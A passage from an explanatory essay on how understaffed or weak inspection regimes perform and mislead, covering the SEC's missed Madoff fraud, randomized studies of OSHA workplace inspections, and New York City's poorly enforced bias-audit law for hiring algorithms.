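Real share purchases leave records with third parties. The Depository Trust Company (DTC) records who holds American shares, and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), then the brokers' self-regulator, held data on trades. The experts Kotz hired from FTI Consulting considered confirming trades with such a third party the most critical step in investigating a possible Ponzi scheme, but none of the five inquiries completed it.

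The 2004 examiners said they had not sent their letter to NASD because the data would take too long to review. There would have been little to review, since Madoff was not trading for his clients. Kotz's staff later compared clients' statements with DTC's records for the day Madoff had testified to the SEC, and immediately saw that he could not have traded the amounts he claimed. Madoff had expected somebody to make this comparison. He "was astonished" that investigators asked for his DTC account number and then did nothing with it, according to Cooley's *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled and Bungled and Bungled and Bungled*, a law firm's summary of the findings.

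SEC Inspector General David Kotz told senators that a single phone call or letter would have exposed the scheme. His office's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) was slightly more cautious. FTI's experts, who prepared it, repeated parts of the 2004 and 2005 examinations and concluded that independent data would have revealed a serious warning sign, and that further inquiry would probably then have led examiners to the Ponzi scheme, or at least to the fictitious trades. The caution is reasonable, because SEC staff twice received answers in 2005 and 2006 suggesting that trades were missing, and did nothing about them.

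### Investors who relied on the SEC

Kotz found that investors who were unsure about Madoff took comfort because the SEC had looked into him, or into firms that did business with him, and found no evidence of fraud. Madoff told potential clients about the examinations and cited them to reassure those who hesitated. Kotz concluded that the SEC's failure to detect the fraud had lent Madoff credibility and encouraged more people to invest.

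The SEC had never certified that Madoff was honest, but his clients treated its silence as certification. The Senate Banking Committee's hearing transcript, *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010), includes Kotz's account of a "very sophisticated" hedge fund investor who had read Markopolos's complaint, which described the fraud in detail. The investor discounted it, saying he knew for sure that Madoff was not running a Ponzi scheme because the SEC would have looked carefully at the complaint and could not have missed one.

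His reasoning would have been sound if the inspectors had been good. Suppose an investor puts the risk of fraud at 20% and believes that each of three examinations had an independent 50% chance of detecting it. After three clean results, the remaining-risk formula gives 3%. If all three examinations skipped the only check that would have exposed the fraud, the risk is still 20%. Repeated inspections therefore provide little extra evidence when they all omit the same necessary check, but an outsider who knows only how many there were can easily mistake them for strong evidence.

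The SEC's 2004 and 2005 examinations of Madoff were "cause examinations", which it opened because of specific suspicions. An investor who knew this, and knew how superficial the examinations had been, should have trusted Madoff less after hearing about them.

### Private firms that did their own checks

Kotz found that numerous private firms, with no legal power to demand information, had done basic checks, seen the same warning signs and concluded that investing with Madoff was unwise. Many did not believe that such an ordinary strategy could earn the returns he reported. Several doubted his options trading because they saw no evidence of anyone on the other side of the trades. Some suspected him of a different crime and had not thought of a Ponzi scheme, but they still kept their money out.

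These firms show that private scrutiny could work against Madoff. Official inspections can displace that scrutiny, as some of the reassured investors had their own doubts but dropped them after hearing about the SEC's examinations. This is better evidence of displacement than the nuclear or biological cases provide, because Kotz's office spoke to people who had relied on the inspections. But the two groups of investors probably differed in other ways, since a firm that can analyse an options strategy is less likely to need the SEC's opinion.

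Madoff's clients also had other reasons to trust him. He had been chairman of the Nasdaq stock market, and Kotz thought his reputation helped explain why many people kept investing. One client had worried about the steady returns, but a statement that arrived three days before Madoff's confession reassured him. The client asked Kotz whether people who receive a bank statement go to the bank to check that their cash is there. He relied on Madoff's paperwork, and might have done so even if the SEC had never examined the firm.

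Nobody knows how much money people invested with Madoff because of the examinations. Kotz established that the examinations influenced some investors, but he did not estimate how many or what they lost. Such an estimate would have to separate people who invested because of the examinations from people who mentioned them to justify a decision they had already made. It would also have to allow for investors who would have found another excuse to ignore their doubts.

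Without the SEC, some hesitant investors would have checked more carefully or stayed out. Others would have been no better protected, because the private firms that rejected Madoff protected their own money but mostly kept their suspicions to themselves. People who had examined his business asked Kotz not to name them, and some called after he published his report to make sure he had not. Warning other investors required someone like Markopolos, who was willing to complain, and an agency competent enough to act on what he said.

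### The ban on claiming SEC approval

American law already has provisions meant to keep investors from mistaking SEC oversight for approval. Section 208 of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 forbids registered advisers to say or imply that a federal agency has approved them or judged their abilities. Section 26 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 provides that the SEC's failure to act does not amount to approval of a security, and makes it illegal to tell a prospective buyer otherwise.

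The ban on advisers implying SEC approval did not apply to Madoff for most of the fraud, because he registered as an adviser only in 2006. A larger weakness is that he could mislead people with a true statement. Kotz told the Senate Banking Committee that Madoff constantly mentioned that the SEC had just been in his offices, "which they were". A lawyer could argue that he was implying approval, but his listeners drew that conclusion themselves and had no reason to report him. The ban was also unlikely to deter a man already committing a far more serious crime.

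Even a perfectly obeyed ban on boasting about inspections would not have helped the hedge fund investor who had read Markopolos's complaint. He was relying on his own beliefs about how the SEC worked, not on anything Madoff had said. Under such a ban, investors still have to guess how likely an inspection body is to detect fraud.

Kotz wanted the SEC to explain to the public what it means when it closes an investigation. That would help most if the explanation were specific. Investors would have learned a great deal from a notice that examiners had looked for front-running in 2005 and had not confirmed that clients' shares existed. The notice would have revealed little to Madoff, who already knew what examiners tend to skip, but it would also have told other fraudsters.

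### Whether money was the cause

Senators disagreed about this at the hearing, and Kotz gave some support to both sides. Charles Schumer, a Democrat, argued that the SEC's 3,650 staff were too few to oversee 35,000 firms and other entities, and wanted the agency to keep the fees it collects. Kotz agreed that a staff shortage had mattered. One examination had no branch chief, the manager who would normally have supported the junior examiners, because nobody was available. Managers set another examination aside in favour of a different matter. Staff may also have kept inquiries narrow, and avoided asking for large amounts of data, because they thought they had too few people to do more.

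Richard Shelby, the committee's senior Republican, asked whether more money alone would have solved the problem. Kotz said it would not. The SEC had spent years on Madoff, and many junior staff had worked hard on the wrong questions. He thought extra staff would not help if they also failed to take the right steps.

Kotz's answer to Shelby is more convincing, because the missing check would have taken so little work. The SEC had enough staff to send two teams to examine Madoff at the same time, so it could have written to NASD. It also had a database that could have prevented the duplication, but examiners had not entered the case and did not search for it. In 2005 and 2006 staff obtained some of the independent information they needed but did not understand it, and more money would not have changed that.

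Inexperience was a more important cause. Nobody on the 2006–07 team had investigated a Ponzi scheme. The SEC employed people who had, but the team did not ask them for help. More money could have reduced this problem by paying for training and specialists. When the SEC advertised six posts for senior examiners with specialised experience in 2009, it received more than 380 applications, although the financial crisis had made recruiting unusually easy. John Walsh, who was running the examinations office, said a larger budget would let him hire such people without waiting for others to leave.

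Two other frauds suggest the same causes. The SEC Office of Inspector General found that a 2005 examination of the investment firm Westridge had missed signs of trouble. In 2009 an experienced examiner and a branch chief judged the firm high risk after only a couple of days of research. The office also found that enforcement staff had decided against further investigation of the financier Allen Stanford without considering the examiners' concerns. In 2002 examiners looked at his firm again, worried that a possible Ponzi scheme was growing, and referred the matter to the enforcement division. Better-trained examiners could have helped in the Westridge case, but in the Stanford case the examiners had already reported their concerns.

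Lack of money may still have encouraged bad habits. Kotz said the SEC put too much emphasis on the number of examinations completed each year. At one point examiners wanted to continue their work at Madoff's firm, and a supervisor told them that time was up. An agency with too few examiners is under pressure to show high coverage, which it can do by making each examination shallower, but it can then find fewer frauds overall. For example, examiners who visit 10% of firms a year and detect 80% of the frauds at those firms find 8% of all frauds, while examiners who visit 30% but detect only 5% find 1.5%.

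### Examiners and coverage since 2008

At the end of 2008 the SEC was responsible for about 11,300 investment advisers. It had roughly 425 staff to examine them and the whole mutual fund industry, or one for every 27 advisers before counting any funds. The SEC aimed to examine the "higher risk" advisers, about 10% of the total, every three years. Meeting that target would take around 380 examinations a year, covering 3% of all advisers. The SEC also examined others at random or after complaints. Coverage of brokers was higher, with the SEC examining about 13% of them in the 2008 financial year and either the SEC or an industry self-regulator examining 57%.

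These numbers are relevant to the last two years of Madoff's fraud, after he registered as an adviser in 2006. According to Kotz, the unit responsible for advisers did not examine him. With more examiners, the SEC might have reached him sooner. But it had already received most of the complaints about him by then, and using them better would have put him at the top of the list for examination, even if the SEC examined no more advisers overall.

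Walsh told the committee that, after the scandal, the SEC began requiring examiners to routinely confirm assets with third parties, and that managers would review all open examinations every quarter. If examiners have kept to these rules, a visit today should be much more likely to detect a fraud like Madoff's, so missing visits for lack of examiners would do more damage than it did in 2005.

That shortage appears to be getting worse. In its budget request for the 2026 financial year, the SEC sought significantly fewer employees in all its major divisions and predicted a significant decline in the share of advisers and brokers it would examine, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025). The firm expected the agency to conduct more of its examinations by correspondence. *SEC's 2026 Examination Priorities for Investment Advisers*, a summary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, says the examinations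 division's plans for the year reflect its reduced resources.

Advisers that the SEC has never examined remain one of its priorities, with an emphasis on those that registered recently, according to Dorsey & Whitney's *SEC 2026 Examination Priorities* (2025). A dishonest adviser in this group can still truthfully tell clients that he is registered with the SEC, which some clients may find almost as reassuring as a recent examination.

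## Workplace inspections in the United States with few inspectors

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that enforces safety rules in American workplaces, has much thinner coverage than the SEC. With its current staff, it would need almost two centuries to visit every workplace once. Economists have nevertheless found fewer injuries after visits by OSHA and by its counterpart in California. Their studies are the best evidence that a severely understaffed inspection body can be better than none.

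### Inspectors and workplaces

The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, counts workplace safety inspectors every year. Its 2026 report, summarised in EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High*, gives 618 federal inspectors and 1,033 in states that run their own programmes. Together they cover 12 million workplaces, about 7,300 for each inspector. The federal inspectors would need 191 years to visit every workplace once, compared with 84 years in 1991. Unions have an interest in making the shortage look bad, but OSHA's own count of federal inspectors is almost the same. Esola (2026), in *OSHA inspector ranks fell sharply before projected 2026 increase, agency says*, reports 629 at the end of September 2025, down from 812 a year earlier.

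Most OSHA inspections follow a complaint or a serious injury, and the agency also targets some dangerous industries. Other workplaces can wait a long time for a visit. According to WTOP News' *OSHA has 6 inspectors to keep 60,000 West Virginia workplaces safe* (2026), two workers died in a chemical reaction at a refining plant near Charleston in the spring of 2026. OSHA had cited the plant for violations in 2018 and had not inspected it again before the accident.

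The law seldom requires OSHA to return to a workplace it has inspected. A separate agency must inspect every underground mine at least four times a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Safety Agencies Show No Signs of Relaxing Enforcement for 2026*. Common Dreams' *'Death on the Job' Report Details Workplace Safety Decline Under Trump* (2026) reports that, according to the AFL-CIO, the mine agency has too few inspectors to do so. By that account, the agency is failing to make visits that people have been told to expect, whereas OSHA never promised regular visits to most workplaces.

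At OSHA's average inspection rate, the threat of a fine should deter very few employers. An employer that has a 1-in-191 chance of inspection each year, and would certainly be fined $40,000 if inspected, faces an expected cost of about $209 a year, which is less than the cost of many repairs. If inspections make workplaces safer, they must do so mainly through something other than the threat of fines, or by targeting some employers much more often than average.

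### Random inspections in California

California's state-run inspection programme selected some workplaces in high-injury industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) used this random selection to estimate the effects of an inspection. Random selection matters because inspectors who respond to accidents tend to arrive after an unusually bad year, and injuries would probably fall the next year even without an inspection.

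The researchers knew which firms the state had selected, but not the full list it had drawn them from, so they matched 409 inspected firms with 409 uninspected ones. Each match had to be in the same industry and region, operate from a single site, have at least 10 employees and have had no inspection in the previous two years. The researchers then compared how the two groups changed between 1996 and 2006, measuring injuries by claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays people hurt at work.

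In the four years after an inspection, inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries than the matched firms, and their injuries cost 26% less in total. If both figures are right, the average claim cost about 18% less, which suggests that inspections prevented a larger share of serious injuries than of minor ones. The researchers found no loss of employment, sales or creditworthiness, and inspected firms were no more likely to close. Scientific American's *Job Killer?* reports slight gains on these measures.

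Levine (2012) told a House committee that his team had analysed the inspections as scientists analyse a clinical trial. But a Department of Labor review with the same title as the study rated the evidence "moderate" because the comparison group was not chosen at random. Inspectors had some discretion to skip firms on the state's list, so a few of the matched firms may have been ones they chose to skip. The researchers reduced this problem by counting a firm as inspected if inspectors had at least attempted a visit. The two groups also had similar injury levels and trends before the inspections, so the inspections probably caused at least part of the later difference.

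The study does not show what would happen if California had no inspectors, since the inspected and uninspected firms both operated under the same agency. The 9.4% figure understates the agency's effect if fear of a visit had already made the uninspected firms safer, and overstates it if insurers and unions would check workplaces more carefully without the agency.

### A larger federal trial

The same three economists later ran a better test using OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting programme. The programme inspected workplaces outside construction with the highest injury rates, typically two to four times the national average, and chose among many of them by lottery. The economists studied 13,251 workplaces that were in the lottery between 2001 and 2010. This time they knew which workplaces had not been selected as well as which had, so they didn't need to construct a comparison group.

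The effect was smaller than in California. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the foundation that supported the research, reports that selecting a workplace for inspection reduced injuries causing days off work by 3% over four years. OSHA inspected about 80% of the workplaces it selected. At the inspected workplaces, the estimated reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about seven times in a hundred, just above the usual cutoff of five. The foundation called the result "highly suggestive" but not yet strong evidence.

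*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), the published paper on the same programme, gives a much larger estimate of 2.4 serious injuries prevented per inspection over five years, a 9% reduction. The extra year explains little of the increase, since both estimates imply about five serious injuries a year at a typical workplace.

A better explanation is that OSHA later inspected 24% of the workplaces that had lost the lottery, which made the comparison group safer and the effect of inspections look smaller. The inspection rate was therefore only 56 percentage points higher among the winners. Dividing the 3% reduction by 0.56 gives about 5%, so this explains some of the gap between 4% and 9%, but probably not all of it. An advantage of the lower estimate is that the researchers committed to its method in advance.

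The inspections look worthwhile even on the lower estimate. Each inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, which is $4,250 per serious injury prevented on that estimate and about $1,400 on the higher one. These figures leave out what employers spent on removing hazards, although the trial found no significant effect on their sales, employment or survival.

Studies without random selection can produce larger estimates. *The evidence is in* describes a ten-year study in Washington State, which found that compensation claims fell by about 25% at businesses with at least one citation and by 5% at businesses with no enforcement. But a business that has just had a bad accident is more likely to receive a citation, and its claims would probably have fallen anyway. The randomised estimates of 4% to 9% are therefore more reliable.

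Federal OSHA inspectors visit too few workplaces to directly reduce national injuries by much. In five years they reach about 2.6% of the workplaces they cover. If they cut injuries there by 9%, the national total falls by about 0.2%. Even if those workplaces have four times the average number of injuries, the total falls by less than 1%. To have a large effect, OSHA's inspections would have to change what happens at workplaces it does not visit.

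### Press releases

There is good evidence that inspections can influence other employers who hear about them. In 2009, OSHA began issuing a press release whenever it fined a workplace at least $40,000 for safety violations. It sent the releases to local media and trade publications, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*.

Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the $40,000 cutoff to measure the effect. A workplace with a $41,000 fine is probably much like one with a $39,000 fine, but under the policy only the first would get a press release. Johnson could therefore compare what happened afterwards at other workplaces nearby in the same industry. His data covered about 150,000 inspections, according to IDP's *What are the impacts of disclosing workplace safety violations by companies?*

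After a press release, the other workplaces complied substantially better and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did, or about two-thirds of the inspections it carried out in West Virginia in a year. At $3,400 each, the 210 inspections would cost about $714,000.

His evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their own workers, which would explain why publicity could achieve so much when the expected fine was so small. The effect may weaken because unions have lost power and many local news outlets are struggling, as the American Economic Association notes in its summary of the research.

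Press releases may also lead employers to overestimate their chance of being inspected, which would make them more careful. Workers who overestimate that chance may trust an unsafe workplace. The same inspections could therefore both deter employers and give workers false assurance, but Johnson's study measured only deterrence.

The results show that a small number of inspections can influence many employers. Press releases cannot replace inspectors, though, because OSHA has nothing to publicise until an inspector finds a serious violation.

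### Choosing where to send inspectors

Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to predict how many injuries an OSHA inspection would prevent at each workplace in the federal programme. They estimated that, with the same number of visits, OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where it could expect to prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many. As in Gujarat, this advantage of targeting over random visits comes from a model rather than a trial of the new method.

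Better targeting also depends on employers reporting injuries honestly, but they have a reason to report fewer if they know that high injury rates attract inspectors. A University of Pennsylvania researcher writing for the Center for Progressive Reform warned that targeting by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many "sheep in wolves' clothing", firms that report injuries but comply fully with the rules. It also misses dangerous firms that under-report or have not yet had a serious accident.

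The Labor Department's inspector general found that, on average, 59% of establishments failed to file their required annual injury reports with OSHA between 2016 and 2020 (*Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness*, Occupational Health & Safety, 2026). OSHA could not tell whether a given establishment had to report, so it could not follow up with those that hadn't.

The inspector general also warned in September 2026 that OSHA might have broken a congressional ban by making nearly 500 inspections of small employers in low-risk industries. OSHA checked 27 of the files and found four inspections that met none of the exceptions to the ban. It attributed the other 23 to coding errors. If those files are typical, OSHA is wasting fewer visits than its records indicate, but the records are a poor basis for deciding where to inspect next.

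### Workplaces with no certificate

OSHA mostly reports faults and does not certify compliance. An employer it has never visited has no certificate to show workers or customers, and cannot truthfully say, as Madoff could, that inspectors recently visited. This removes one of the main ways a weak inspection body can mislead people. An exception is the Voluntary Protection Program, in which employers that undergo an on-site evaluation can gain exemption from inspections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Workplace Safety Chief Calls New Inspectors Top Priority*. If that evaluation misses a hazard, the exemption makes it less likely that a later inspection will find it.

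People can still assume that a workplace without citations has passed an inspection. Workers at the plant near Charleston, which went eight years without a citation, might have thought so. WTOP News explained that the law usually requires no regular inspections, presumably because many readers would assume otherwise.

Nobody knows how common this mistake is. The economists measured injuries, compliance and business performance, but not anyone's confidence. Their results do limit how much harm false assurance could have done at inspected workplaces. The injury totals there already include any extra injuries caused by workers or managers becoming careless after a visit, and they still appear to have fallen. The studies cannot rule out harm at workplaces OSHA never visits, where people may wrongly believe somebody is checking.

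### The loss of inspectors in 2025

OSHA lost more than a fifth of its inspectors in the year to September 2025, although its budget, about $632 million, was the same as in 2023. The administration asked for $582.4 million for 2026, but Congress rejected most of the proposed cuts, according to Barab (2026), a former OSHA official. The immediate shortage was therefore more of people than of money. Mondaq's *Fewer OSHA Inspections Causing Alarm* reports that David Keeling, the head of OSHA, has said he aims to fill 180 vacant inspector posts. In November 2026, the inspector general still listed limited inspection resources among OSHA's problems.

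Enforcement fell along with staffing. Mondaq quotes a letter from senators saying that OSHA made 20% fewer inspections between April and September 2025 than in the same months of 2024, and found 42% fewer wilful violations. Wilful violations per inspection therefore fell by about 28%. Employers may have behaved better, but inspectors may also have had less time to build difficult cases, or managers may have wanted fewer of them.

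OSHA's penalties in the first nine months of 2025 totalled $94 million, 47% below the level for the same months in earlier years, according to Insurance Journal's *Senators Sound Alarm After New Data Shows Fewer OSHA Inspections, Fines* (2026). The senators warned that employers who do not expect heavy fines may take less care. Johnson's research supports their concern, because fewer large fines would also mean fewer violations for OSHA to publicise.

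It is too early to say whether more workers are getting hurt. Truthout's *Report Finds Workers Are Less Safe After Trump's First Year in Office* relies on figures for penalties and enforcement cases, not injuries. Mehta (2026) summarises the latest official injury data in *Workplace safety news*. The data cover 2024, before most of the staff losses, and show 2.3 injuries per 100 workers in private industry, a 20-year low. The rate was 10.9 in 1972, according to OSHA's *Commonly Used Statistics*, and it has kept falling for decades while inspectors covered a shrinking share of workplaces. Other changes in American working life have evidently affected injury rates more than the number of inspectors has.

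National statistics may never show the effect of the cuts. If inspections stay 20% below the 34,696 that OSHA made in the 2024 financial year, it will make about 6,900 fewer each year. If each inspection prevents 0.8 to 2.4 serious injuries, one year's missing inspections would lead to 5,600 to 16,700 more such injuries over the following four or five years. This estimate is probably high, because it assumes that every missing inspection would have been at a high-injury workplace like those in the federal trial. American employers record more than two million injuries a year, so an increase of this size would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

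## New York City's audit law for hiring algorithms

New York City requires employers to publish audits of the hiring software they use, whereas OSHA's inspectors report violations and certify almost no workplaces. The city enacted the requirement, Local Law 144, in 2021 and began to enforce it in July 2023. It was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). Private auditors test the software, and a city agency is supposed to check that employers comply.

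### What employers must do

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or artificial intelligence to score, rank or classify candidates for a job or promotion. It applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. One company can therefore need an audit while another using the same program does not, depending on how much weight each says its recruiters give the result.

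An employer covered by the law must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that software will assess them. Candidates may ask for a different kind of assessment, but the employer need not offer one unless another law requires it. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so the most an employer can be fined for a single continuing violation is $547,500 a year. The law doesn't specify whether a violation means one program, one job advertisement or one applicant.

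The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces these duties, but it keeps no public collection of the audits. The law also does not forbid biased software. An employer that publishes a terrible result has complied, and the department has said in its guidance that the employer does not have to act on the findings, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. Laws against discrimination still apply, but other agencies enforce them.

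### The impact ratio

Auditors compare how the software treats men and women, different racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two. For software that selects candidates, they calculate each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who go forward, and then its impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group

If 200 men and 100 women apply and the software advances 60 men and 24 women, the selection rates are 30% and 24%. The women's impact ratio is 0.24/0.30, or 0.8. Federal agencies have generally regarded a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

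Some software scores candidates instead of selecting them. For these tools, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. However, employers choose their own cut-offs and may interview far fewer than half. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.33.

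Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same program. Suppose the program advances 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women under one employer's settings, and 450 of 900 of each under other employers' settings. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.5 at the first employer but 0.95 in the pooled data, and the first employer can publish the pooled figure as its own. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and often could not tell how much of an employer's own data its audit contained. An employer could in theory rely on an audit that contained none of its own data.

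Many applicants do not state their sex or race, and auditors leave them out of the ratio. If software advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.9. But if the software also rejected 50 women who did not state their sex, the women's actual rate is 45 out of 150 and the ratio is 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues found such missing data in 83% of the audits. Where an audit gave the number of missing applicants, they recalculated its ratios under the worst assumption for each group, and 70% could have been below 0.8. That assumption is extreme, and the share falls to 28% if the missing applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the others.

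A few audits tested almost nothing. When an employer has too little real data, the auditor may use invented "test data", and some auditors generated applicants' scores at random. Random scores come out about equal for every group, even if the software discriminates against real applicants. The law also lets auditors omit any group that is less than 2% of the data, which mostly excludes Indigenous applicants, and it doesn't require tests for discrimination by age, disability or pregnancy.

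### Why a missing audit proves nothing

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University look for audits as a job seeker would. The researchers listed employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, the country's top 100 internship providers, and employers from their own earlier search for audits. They removed companies far from New York and chose 391 of the remaining 511 at random. Students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites.

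Researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (5%) had posted an audit. The rate among similar employers was probably lower, because the list included some that the researchers already knew had published one.

Wright and colleagues explain why these numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer for which the students found no audit might not use such software, might have decided its software fell outside the law, or might have posted the audit somewhere they did not look. It might also never have heard of the law, or have paid for an audit and hidden the result. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell whether the absence of an audit is a violation. Anywhere from none to all of the 253 employers with New York jobs and no audit that the students could find may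 have been breaking the law.

Consumer Reports, which worked with the researchers, emailed employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. They may have been right, but they were assessing themselves, so their replies do not settle whether the law applied.

Inspectors know which workplaces are factories, although a factory with no recorded violations may never have been visited. In New York, an outsider could search the website of every employer in the city and still not know which of them needed an audit. Wright and colleagues recommend applying the law to any software that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives the result, and requiring employers to file their audits in one place. Either change would help outsiders more than searching for longer.

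### Which audits employers publish

The audits that the students found were remarkably favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But people in the audit industry told researchers in a related study that many of the programs on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had posted an audit with two ratios below 0.8 and removed it before the students began their search.

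Employers have a good reason to hide a bad result, because a published audit of hiring software can become evidence against them in a discrimination case, which could cost them much more than the city's fines. By contrast, a court may count a DNA laboratory's compliance with an audit standard in its favour. Hiding bad results distorts what the public sees. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half of the results are below 0.8. If all 50 employers with good results publish them, but only five of the others do, readers will see 55 audits and find a problem in 9% of them, when the true figure is 50%.

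Gerchick and colleagues found less favorable results in the later collection, where 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. A single audit can report dozens of ratios, so this does not contradict the earlier count, but it shows that some employers publish results that could embarrass them.

### The state's audit of the city

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

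The department mostly waited for complaints. It received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by a technology vendor. One reason was that the city's 311 helpline misdirected callers. When the state's auditors made 12 test calls to the helpline, only three reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. To complain, people also had to know that software had assessed them and that the law covered it.

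Complaints were so rare that employers had little reason to fear a fine. If 1,000 employers in the city used software covered by the law, one complaint a year would give each a 1-in-1,000 chance of facing a complaint that year. Even if every complaint led to the maximum daily fine for a full year, the expected cost to each employer would be about $550 a year.

The department checked 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies posted the results. If all 17 were real, the department had detected about 6% of them, half the rate at which Gujarat's old auditors reported excess particulates. The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the department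 checked only employers that had made some effort to comply.

Limited funding only partly explains this. The department said that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints, which is believable. But it had written a workbook for such investigations and did not use it, and it did not consult the city's technology office about possible violations. Reviewers who had already opened 32 audits could have asked that office for help at little cost. As in the SEC's handling of Madoff, the expertise they lacked was available nearby.

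Lack of legal power is a disputed explanation. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no authority to investigate on its own. The comptroller's office concluded that the department could have acted without a complaint, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, one of the busiest auditors under the law, which would probably gain from stricter enforcement. The department's review of the 32 companies suggests that it could at least read published audits without waiting for a complaint.

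### Changes in 2026

The department told the comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It had two complaints and a review that missed most of the problems, so it would have seen little evidence either way. Still, it accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the software. DLA Piper advised employers in January 2026 to prepare for more investigations and higher penalties.

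The department refused to study why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. It also declined to investigate every potential violation that the state's auditors had found, though it said it might look at some. The changes it promised should therefore improve how it handles complaints and reviews published audits, but do little about employers that publish nothing.

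In December 2025, New York State amended its Human Rights Law to state explicitly that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended them. By contrast, President Trump had ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give such cases low priority. The amendment makes it riskier for New York employers to use biased software without testing it, but also riskier to publish bad test results. Illinois has gone further than New York City. Since January 2026, using AI in employment decisions there has been a civil rights violation if the effect is discriminatory, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

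### What stricter enforcement would not fix

The city could correct some of the law's failures by spending more. With enough staff, the department could question employers that have posted no audit, check their claims that the law does not apply, and catch the errors that the comptroller's office caught. More employers would post audits, and bad results would be harder to hide.

The published ratios would still be based on the median score and pooled data, because the rules allow both. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules also let auditors decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors have had trouble getting the data they wanted, partly because most employers rent the software from a vendor that the law does not regulate. Stanford University research reported by Dunham (2026) in *Your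 AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* suggests the problem continues, since hiring tools could pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

DNA laboratories have a similar problem even when they follow their audit standard. Jin and colleagues found that the standard's drafters wanted laboratories to test the whole process, including the people who use the software, but the audits mainly measured how the software performed. An audit of the software alone misses human decisions such as an analyst's estimate of how many people's DNA is in a sample, which can greatly change the result, or a recruiter's choice of cut-off, which can change who gets an interview. Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify the minimum tests and who must do them, which costs an enforcement agency almost nothing but gives auditors more work.

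### Whether the audits misled anyone

The audits themselves probably gave few job seekers false assurance. Trained students often failed to find one in half an hour, after clicking through an average of 19 pages, and most of the documents they identified as audits were not audits. The audits they did find included too little explanation to help an applicant make any decision.

News of the law reached more people. Gerchick and colleagues quote early coverage saying that companies would have to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist", which the law has never required. Later articles said that the law had "largely failed" and that everyone ignored it, which would have corrected an attentive reader's impression. But Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) still includes New York City among places whose laws "require measurable bias controls", although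 employers there only have to measure bias, not control it.

Vendors have used the audits as endorsements. One wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. A dashboard based entirely on test data showed every result in green, for "clear". One auditor declared that programs had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a program. Some vendors published audits in the law's first month although the law did not require them to, presumably because customers wanted to see them.

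This is fairly good evidence of audit washing by a few companies, but nobody has measured whether their customers believed them. The applicants most likely to have been harmed are those who applied to a cautious employer that bought the software only because of a favourable audit. An employer that needed an audit only to satisfy the city would probably have bought the software anyway. Whether applicants were worse off also depends on how biased human recruiters would have been, and no law requires employers to disclose that.

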